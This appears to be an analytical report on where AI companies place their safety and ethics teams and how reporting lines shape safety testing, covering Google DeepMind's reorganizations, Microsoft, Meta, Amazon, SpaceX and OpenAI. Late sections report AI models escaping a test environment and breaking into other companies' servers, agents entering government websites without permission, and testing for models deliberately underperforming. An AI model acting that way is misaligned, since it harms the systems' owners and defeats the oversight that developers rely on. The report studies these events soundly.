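Everyone interviewed in these studies chose to take part. Rakova and colleagues found some participants through the recommendations of earlier ones, who may have suggested people with similar views. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Frustrated staff may have been keener to take part, which would make companies look worse than they are. But staff with the most damaging stories may also have had the strongest reasons to refuse.

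Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers outside this group, all at large technology companies, about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. A team that product managers haven't heard of can't have much influence over their launches, though six people are far too few to represent an industry.

### From ethics staff to safety staff

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The more recent studies describe more specialized jobs, regular fairness tests and internal review boards. In some companies, good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers interviewed the same 26 people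 in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to work within deadlines and budgets set by product teams or model developers, which left time for only superficial tests. Startups had even more trouble finding resources than large companies, so belonging to a conglomerate may have some advantages.

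The number of studies makes this finding look stronger than it is. Most relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. If people with complaints are more likely to agree to an interview, the interview studies will all have the same bias, however many there are. Several members of the review team also worked at Microsoft, although their conclusions are unfavorable to large companies.

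Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and explanations of how a model reached its answer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable interview study of staff who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. *Organization Matters*, the 2025 study of AI red teamers, comes closest. Frontier safety staff may be reluctant to give interviews because they work in small teams, where a colleague might recognize them from an anonymous quotation, and because of confidentiality agreements.

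A tester who finds that a model could help someone build a weapon may be in a different position from the earlier ethics staff. She doesn't have to explain why the finding matters, and her company may have promised publicly to run the test. But a formal role does not always bring authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's 2025 policy, under which a safety group made recommendations, while the chief executive or someone he chose made the final decisions and provided the resources. The group could be very influential under that policy, but it still had to persuade whoever made the decision.

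Some people would prefer a veto. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for something similar. They compare AI releases with rocket launches, in which one "no-go" from any station stops the countdown and "Nobody has to win the argument." They also want a named person or body to answer for each decision to go ahead despite a serious warning.

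The Challenger disaster shows how such a system can fail. Thiokol first advised NASA not to launch, as its engineers wanted, but its managers reversed this advice after NASA objected. An engineer can be sure of stopping a launch she thinks is unsafe only if she holds a veto herself. But if everybody has one, someone may stop a launch over a trivial risk, as the safety head would in the release example.

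### Where the sources agree

The leaked memos, court testimony and interviews suggest that safety work struggles when it lowers a metric that managers have to defend. The Microsoft review fits this pattern less directly, through its findings on neglected investment and unreplaced keys. The agreement carries some weight because the sources have different biases. Haugen was looking for evidence of harm, the states' lawyers wanted to win a case, the review board wanted to explain a break-in, and the interviewees wanted better conditions for their work. However, none of them was looking for launches that a safety team had quietly improved.

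The sources give less support for moving a safety team under a more senior boss. Facebook's integrity staff could take a proposal to the chief executive, but he refused it because of the engagement score. The ethics staff mostly asked for time, money and the right to require changes. Lobbyists' influence over content rules is a more plausible example of harm from a reporting line, but the evidence is mainly complaints by former staff and a few disputed decisions.

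Software companies could provide much better evidence than this because they test many changes before launch. Facebook could measure how a proposed fix affected false posts and engagement. A complete list of such proposals, with the test results and decisions, would show how much engagement the company was willing to give up for a given reduction in harm. It would also show whether that amount changed when the safety team got a new boss or its managers got new targets.

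## Google's repeated moves of its AI safety teams

Google has moved groups of AI safety and ethics staff at least five times since 2021, a rare case of one company trying several placements, including one it had tried before. Because the moves all happened within one company, differences between companies cannot explain what changed from one move to the next. But Google's leaders, products and competitors often changed at about the same time, which may explain some of it.

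### DeepMind's attempts to stay independent

Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted limits on what Google could do with their work. Google agreed to set up an ethics board but never published the members' names. According to a Verge article about staff protests, Google also promised that DeepMind's technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes.

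DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) describes "long-running tensions" between the two. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, rather than an independent body.

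An independent board could have given DeepMind's staff someone to turn to when they disagreed with Google, but Google might still have prevailed. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive and used it in November 2023, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Competition was probably at least as important a reason for the merger. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier, and Google had responded by declaring a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

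Alphabet, Google's parent company, also stopped reporting DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets" that year, a category for investments with less immediate impact. According to Fortune (2023), it moved them to corporate costs because its other businesses were using more of DeepMind's technology. This doesn't show who set DeepMind's budget, but it is consistent with DeepMind shifting from long-term research to supplying Google's products.

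In October 2024 DeepMind took over the Gemini chatbot app. According to Mobile World Live, the head of the app team began reporting to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and Google expected the change to bring new models into the app faster. Any safety team inside DeepMind was now part of a unit that also had to please consumers.

### Five moves

| When | Staff | New place | Position relative to the people building AI |
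|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ethics and fairness researchers | One group within Google Research | Near other researchers, outside the product teams |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Global affairs | Outside the units it reviewed |
| Early 2024 | Most of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and safety | Outside the units it reviewed |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google DeepMind | Inside the unit that builds Gemini |
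| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 AI responsibility staff | Global affairs | Outside the unit that builds Gemini |

The 2021 change followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers objected to the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google put the Ethical AI team and several others under one vice president, Marian Croak. That month it also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its code of conduct.

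Having one senior boss may have helped the researchers get money and attention. But Croak reported to Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, who had defended the decision to hold back the paper. The new arrangement therefore did little to address the original complaint that managers could stop researchers from publishing unwelcome findings.

The Responsible Innovation team checked whether internal projects followed Google's AI principles, the rules it adopted in 2018 for developing and using AI. In 2022 Google placed the team in global affairs, the division that handles legal matters, public policy and lobbying. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) describes the team as the company's main internal watchdog for AI ethics and says it sat in the division's Office of Compliance and Integrity.

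This placement could help if compliance staff have the authority to insist on a review. But the team had only about 30 people, far too few to follow every AI project at Google, so it must have depended heavily on what product teams chose to tell it.

In early 2024 the team lost its leader, and Google broke it up. About 90% of its staff moved to trust and safety, which deals with harmful uses of Google's products. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

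Soon afterwards Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people because it had produced inaccurate images of historical figures. The developers had probably finished most of the work before the team's break-up, and the old team might have approved the product anyway, so the break-up may not have caused the failure.

### Moving closer to the models

In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI researchers from Google Research to DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that this would bring the researchers "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) noted the recent trouble with Gemini's images, though Pichai did not give that as the reason for the move.

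Pichai's explanation is the usual argument for an embedded team. The disadvantage was that the researchers' managers were now also responsible for releasing the model.

Pichai said Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central trust and safety team, where it was investing more in AI testing. In principle, this gave Google some safety staff embedded in the unit that built the models, with close access to them, and others whose managers were outside that unit.

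Pichai also said that Google was standardizing launch requirements for AI features. This could have affected safety decisions more than either move. Even a tester who reports to a junior manager can hold up a product that has not passed a required test, provided nobody on the product team can waive the requirement. Pichai did not say who could grant exceptions.

DeepMind had meanwhile formed its own safety organization. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes how the organization combined an existing research group with a new team working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, led the organization. Its work included preventing bad medical advice and making models better at expressing uncertainty, so its job included improving the models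 as well as judging them.

### Two years inside DeepMind

Moving responsibility staff into DeepMind did not ensure that Google published safety information on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. On April 2 a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published one a week later.

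Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the safety report came out weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The delay does not show that the tests were late or poor, since the people who ran them may have had no say in when Google published the results. Still, the delay came after Google had moved its researchers closer to the models, so later delays would not by themselves be evidence that moving them out was a mistake.

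Google also loosened its limits on military work during this period. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

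Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June. He had campaigned against it inside the company for months and tried to win Dean's support. His case shows that working inside the laboratory gave a safety researcher little influence over how Google would use the models. It provides little evidence about how DeepMind treated test results, because Turner was objecting to a contract rather than reporting a failed test.

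Some of DeepMind's London staff tried to gain influence by forming a union. Nolan calls this the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service for workplace disputes.

The 2014 promise might have been harder to abandon if an outside board had been able to enforce it. Without such a board, the company that made the promise could abandon it on its own.

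### Hassabis gives up running DeepMind

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind. Some news reports described his new job as chairman, while others emphasized his role as a scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, named him both Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet. He also continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

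Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president, not Hassabis's old title of chief executive. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams.

Hassabis would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and other leaders, but he had handed over day-to-day operations. Kavukcuoglu would now have the power to settle disputes between testers and the people preparing a launch, though Hassabis could still give his opinion.

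The change may have been smaller in practice than it looked. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in 赵's article on the reorganization, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, that Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind's research for quite a while. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

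Kavukcuoglu took over at a difficult moment. In May, Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. By Nolan's count, it had missed three deadlines by early August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google giving too little priority to coding. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up.

In his message to staff, Pichai called for more speed, though he also wrote of the importance of shaping AGI's future. A leader who takes over a late project has a strong reason to avoid another delay, even if he isn't told to cut back on testing. Nobody has published evidence that Kavukcuoglu cut back on it.

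Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving there from London and that DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu.

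The two accounts are partly about different things. Researchers can choose their projects and stay in London while someone in California decides when to release Gemini. Who makes the release decision matters more for safety testing than where most of the researchers work.

Dean left Google on the same day to start a company with another senior engineer. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean thought leaving a public company would give him more freedom to make decisions that were not in its financial interest. He was talking mainly about scientific discoveries, but DeepMind's founders had wanted independence for a similar reason.

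### Ninety people move to global affairs

About three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. She had seen the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES described the transfer as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

The staff belonged to an AI responsibility team that tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The staff also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's report.

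Some of them feared that the move would make their research less independent and give them less access to what Gemini's developers were doing. They might then not know which questions to ask. For example, a tester who hears that developers are training a model on laboratory procedures can prepare a test of whether it would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but one who learns this from the final documentation may have only a few days to do so.

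Drecksler (2026) says in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that staff raised these concerns with their managers. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The requests suggest that these employees took the problem seriously, but they don't prove that the move would damage safety. The employees may also have preferred DeepMind's prestige or better prospects for a research career.

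Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety. It said that by bringing its responsibility teams together, "we're strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". In 2024, it had given nearly the opposite reason for moving staff, which was to bring them closer to the models.

Both reasons could be sound. Two years of working beside developers may have given the testers contacts and methods they could keep after moving. A larger central group might also notice the same fault in two products, or share specialists whom no single team could afford to hire. But Google did not explain in its statement how the testers would keep the access it had considered important enough to justify the earlier move.

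### The teams that stayed

DeepMind kept some of its safety staff. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a Daily News article, says that these included the teams working on model behavior, privacy and security, and that the departing team would still be able to use DeepMind's computing resources. Daily News is a small aggregator that gives no source for these details, so they are less certain than the transfer itself.

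If the account is right, the split roughly follows the first two parts of the three lines model, because the teams that shape Gemini's behavior stay with the developers while the team that assesses its dangers reports to a different boss.

The division is unlikely to be that neat. A security team may both protect a model and assess whether hackers could steal it. Dragan's group also worked on monitoring and on frameworks for judging risk. DeepMind probably still has people who assess models that their own unit built.

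Continued access to computers would help the testers, but they still depend on DeepMind, the unit they are supposed to check, if it can reduce their share when it needs more for training. One engineer told Nolan that Google's usual response to a struggling project was a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", so the testers could lose much of their promised access when a model is late.

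### Access, authority and lobbying

The move to global affairs takes the testers out of the reporting line of Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for releasing Gemini. This may partly address the worry in 2024 that embedded researchers would have to please the people behind the product.

But their new division has its own interests. Suppose an inconclusive test suggests that a new model might help someone make a chemical weapon. An executive in global affairs has no release date to meet and may worry about how governments would react if someone misused the model, so she could support a delay more readily than a product manager would. She may also ask the testers to publish less of the result because she worries that a politician will quote it in a campaign for stricter laws.

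So the move could make Google more careful about launches and less open about risks. Facebook's content policy staff, who shared a boss with its lobbyists, faced a similar conflict over political posts. No published example yet shows Google's lobbyists changing or suppressing a test result.

More authority could make up for some loss of access if Google acted on a larger share of the testers' findings than before. But in its statement, Google described the team as informing safety decisions, a much weaker role than approving a launch. The team may have other powers Google did not mention. If it can only advise, Kavukcuoglu's staff could still go ahead with a launch over the team's objections, and the team's new position would help mainly by giving it another way to raise concerns with Pichai.

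The Responsible Innovation team had spent about two years in global affairs before Google broke it up. The breakup is a reason to doubt that the new arrangement will last, although it does not show that the old one failed. The two teams also needed different kinds of access. A reviewer can check a project against written principles by reading a description and interviewing the people in charge. Testing whether a model can provide instructions for making a weapon requires access to the model, ideally including versions without the usual safeguards, and people who know how to get the best performance out of it.

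### The first safety report after the planned move

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, about eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over and about four weeks after the planned transfer. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and defense against cyberattacks, and said it would be "rolling out soon".

Google released safety information for Gemini 4 Argon much faster than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated the same month. The report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, possible misuse of the model, and tests by independent outsiders. It also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

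So Google was still publishing results on the dangers that the departing team had studied. It had also covered some of them before the move, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. There, Google said it had used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists to work out how a model might help someone cause severe harm. It called the resulting estimates "highly uncertain". Similar sections in both reports show that Google kept reporting on the topic, but not whether its tests became more or less thorough.

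No one can yet tie any of these outcomes to the move. Developers test a model over months, and much of the work on Argon may have happened while the responsibility team was still in DeepMind. Even if the team had lost most of its access in early September, the report could still have contained nearly all the same results.

Other events could explain the fuller and faster report. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other companies' servers in July. Those break-ins gave all developers a reason to show that they were being careful. Google also signed a White House accord on AI the day before it announced Argon. Its critics had complained loudly about the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, so Google may have learned to publish sooner.

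Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page provides a longer record, listing new or updated cards on August 26 and 27, September 2 and 24, October 6 and 13, and November 5. There is no sign that publication stopped after the planned move, but the page does not always distinguish new cards from revised ones. The number of cards also does not show whether the testers saw a model in time to change it.

The next major Gemini model should be more informative, because the team will have been in global affairs for most or all of the model's development. Outsiders would learn most if Google published when the testers first received the model, what changes they requested and how the developers responded. A good result would still need careful interpretation, because some experienced testers might leave because of the move, and their replacements could be better or worse for reasons unrelated to whom they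 report to.

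## Where frontier AI sits at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX

If Google's testers and Kavukcuoglu's staff disagree about a Gemini launch, they can take the dispute to Sundar Pichai, who is responsible for all of Alphabet's businesses. The table compares Google with four other conglomerates that build their own large models. Most of the answers are for late 2026, but Amazon's structure dates from December 2025 and SpaceX's from February 2026, and either company may have reorganized since. An answer marked "Unknown" may still be public.

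| | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of frontier AI | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Ali Farhadi, for Microsoft's own models | Alexandr Wang | Peter DeSantis | Elon Musk |
| That person's boss | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Unknown | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Andy Jassy, chief executive | The board; Musk is chief executive |
| Revenue the boss answers for | All of Alphabet's, mostly advertising | Unknown | All of Meta's, nearly all advertising | All of Amazon's, including retail and cloud | All of SpaceX's, including launches and satellite internet |
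| Where safety testers sit | Some in DeepMind, some in global affairs | A central office reviews sensitive projects; the model testers' place is unknown | At least some in the superintelligence unit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who pays for their staff and computing | Unknown, though DeepMind reportedly still supplies computing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether testers can stop a release | Google says only that they inform decisions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
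| What top executives' pay depends on | Partly the return on Alphabet's shares | Financial results and individual performance, including security | Zuckerberg takes a $1 salary but owns a large stake | Mainly shares received over several years | Unknown |

The chief executive of any of these companies can presumably stop a release. It is much less clear whether a tester can, or who decides how many tests testers may run. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team is independent in practice.

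At Google, Meta and Amazon, the head of frontier AI reports directly to the chief executive. This keeps the AI unit out of the advertising or cloud sales department, but the chief executive, who settles the unit's disputes, is still responsible for the whole company's revenue. Because he has so many other businesses to run, he may also simply approve what the head of AI recommends, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

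### Microsoft's builders, sellers and reviewers

Microsoft relied mostly on OpenAI's models for years, but it now has a Superintelligence team that builds its own. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi, who leads the team, wants Microsoft to become self-sufficient in AI and to tune its models for specific industries.

Other executives run the products that use AI. Jacob Andreou, who runs the Copilot assistant, oversaw 11,000 people in June and was merging the consumer and business teams (Constantin, 2026, *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*). Charles Lamanna runs a second group, called Copilot, Agents and Platform. Both men gained subordinates in October when the head of Office and LinkedIn announced that he was leaving (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

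This arrangement could protect Farhadi's team from sales targets. If Andreou wants a model by a certain date and Farhadi's testers want another month, Andreou has to persuade someone outside his group. The protection would be much weaker if Farhadi reported to an executive who was also responsible for Copilot's sales.

Microsoft also changed how it presents its results to investors. It will divide its business into two segments instead of three, including one called "Agents and Infra", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026). Despite the headline, this does not necessarily change who reports to whom inside the company. It could still affect safety decisions if investors start to watch agent sales more closely, because a missed sales target would then be more visible.

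Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules and reviews projects that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. It has been part of the legal and corporate affairs division, outside the product groups. The office received more than 900 sensitive cases between 2019 and 2023, so product teams did use it, but that number doesn't measure how often a review changed a product.

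Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a release review board, the Deployment Safety Board. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. When the New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then acknowledged it. Evidently a product team could release a model to the public without the board's approval, at least in a small test. The episode is four years old, so it is poor evidence about Microsoft's current reviews, but it is a reason to ask whether launching without approval is technically impossible or only against the rules.

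Microsoft is the only company in the table known to have linked top executives' pay to a form of safety. For its 2025 fiscal year, a third of the individual-performance part of their annual bonus depended on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity determined a much smaller part of their total pay, most of which came in shares. It also covers only some of the dangers of a frontier model, since a model could help people make weapons even if the company's systems were secure.

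### Meta's superintelligence unit

Meta put its AI work into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to lead it. Wang reports to Mark Zuckerberg. Because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, the board can't easily overrule him if he sides with Wang against a safety team.

Meta's AI unit is under heavy financial pressure even though it has no product division above it. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes the project as a bet of more than $100 billion and reports a warning from Meta's chief financial officer that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Advertising pays for the project, so the unit can survive a delayed model more easily than a startup could. But Zuckerberg has so much at stake that he may not treat a delay as minor.

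In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit, including some at its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. It also cut staff who reviewed products for privacy and other risks, saying that automated checks could do more of the routine work. Automated checks can be faster and more consistent than tired reviewers, but they will probably catch mainly the problems their designers expected, much like the credit scores the American loan officers relied on.

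In June 2026 Meta tried to add safety expertise by hiring people from Virtue AI, a security startup that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The recruits included the startup's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026). By early October Meta was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He added that the superintelligence unit was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

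Nobody has published evidence that the newcomers had found something Meta did not want to hear. They had only about three months to learn how the unit worked and win their colleagues' trust. The spokesman's answer also suggests that Meta's remaining safety staff mostly work inside the unit that builds the models, as DeepMind's did after 2024. They should have good access, but they would have to report their findings through Wang or bypass him.

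The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) describes Wang's call for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems. Zuckerberg has argued that developers should decide their own pace rather than be regulated from outside, according to 전. If both men act on these views at work, Meta's testers might find Wang more sympathetic than Zuckerberg, his boss. Making the testers more independent of Wang would then do little to help them.

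### Amazon and SpaceX

In December 2025 Amazon moved its general AI group, which builds the Nova models, into a larger organization that also designs chips and works on quantum computing. Peter DeSantis, who had spent many years in Amazon's cloud business, took charge of the organization. The AI group's previous head, Rohit Prasad, had reported directly to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, so the move added a layer of management between Jassy and the people who build the models.

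The new layer could help or hurt safety. DeSantis has run services whose customers notice failures within minutes, which could make him careful about releases. But he may also see a new model as a way to sell Amazon's chips, which would give him another reason to want it on time. If he also controls the testers' computing power, he can decide whether scarce chips go to a safety test or a training run.

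Amazon has avoided tying executives' shares to specific targets such as annual sales. This makes its pay scheme closer than most to the kind that works best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when work is hard to measure. But executives still gain if a successful launch raises the share price.

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. xAI had merged with the social network X the year before, so the purchase put all three businesses in one group under Musk. Also in February 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI had neglected safety, and one described its safety organization as dead. They may have had grievances, so their account needs support from people who stayed.

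Grok's best-known failures also came before the purchase, so SpaceX's ownership can't have caused them. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and around the start of 2026 users got it to produce sexualized pictures of real people. X's interest in keeping its users engaged might have contributed to these failures.

SpaceX could improve safety decisions about Grok. Its engineers have years of experience with formal launch reviews, and NASA has examined the capsule they use to carry astronauts. But rocket engineers check whether known parts will work within known limits, while chatbot reviewers have to consider whatever millions of users might ask. Musk would also have to give Grok's reviewers a say similar to that of launch reviewers, and he is the boss of both the people who build Grok and anyone who might object.

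### OpenAI's safety teams

Safety work is not necessarily more secure at developers without a conglomerate parent. OpenAI has no parent, although Microsoft owns a large part of it, and OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or moved its safety teams.

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The article also reports that the AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader resigned, and that a new Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026.

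The promise of computing power was an unusually specific budget commitment to a safety team. Former staff told Fortune in 2024 that the team had never received close to the promised 20%. If they were right, the team had a prominent place in the company and the promise of a generous budget, but had to compete with product teams for computing power.

A team's work can continue after the team is broken up. Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI moved the members of the Mission Alignment team to other divisions. They may have had more influence there than in a small group of their own. But a team that has been split up can no longer object as a group, and no single manager is responsible for the question it was studying.

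In July 2026 OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentator's newsletter. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff that the change would give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Pichai made nearly the same argument in 2024 for moving researchers into DeepMind. Critics thought the change would make it harder for the safety teams to delay a product.

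Chen's memo also acknowledged that OpenAI was training models more often and that release cycles had become much shorter. Early access is especially useful at that pace, but the safety teams' managers also feel deadlines more directly, because Chen is responsible for the research that has to meet them.

The reorganization coincided with many departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year. People leave fast-growing AI companies for many reasons, including well-paid offers elsewhere, but frequent departures make it hard for a safety team to build the personal relationships that the ethics staff in earlier interviews depended on.

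### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

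凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, adds that the two employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions after the warning. Staff said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

The reporting line did not stop the two employees from getting their warning to people at the top who could have acted on it. Anna Stepanov also reached the top when she took her proposal to Zuckerberg. In both cases the executives had a competing target, a release date at OpenAI and an engagement score at Facebook. No parent company imposed OpenAI's date.

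The emails predate the attack, so hindsight did not influence them. But the newspaper published only part of the exchange, and other employees may have sent warnings that turned out to be wrong. It is also unclear whether the monitoring the senders wanted would have stopped the escape, since monitoring can reveal a break-in in progress without preventing the first step.

According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that the repository did not contain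 model weights.

The complaints became more newsworthy in October, when US agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted, and restricting access to code would not have stopped someone from hiding a recorder. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed that its security program identifies and responds to risks.

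OpenAI has since put Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, in charge of securing its internal systems. One person told AsiaOne that Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August. A product executive can move engineers to security on a scale that a separate security chief seldom could, but Sottiaux can also send them back when a product is late.

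### Pauses and a cancelled release

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI paused some training and kept on hold its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Smaller runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI would devote more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. The company said its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the attack.

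In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again gone beyond their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried about what it might do without permission. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

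This is some evidence that an embedded safety team can stop a launch. Jain's team had moved under the research leadership only two months earlier, and OpenAI had a strong reason to release the model because it was preparing to go public. But the company was also under intense scrutiny, with Altman about to speak at its annual conference and Brockman due at a White House meeting on AI. A decision made at a quieter time would be better evidence of the team's usual influence.

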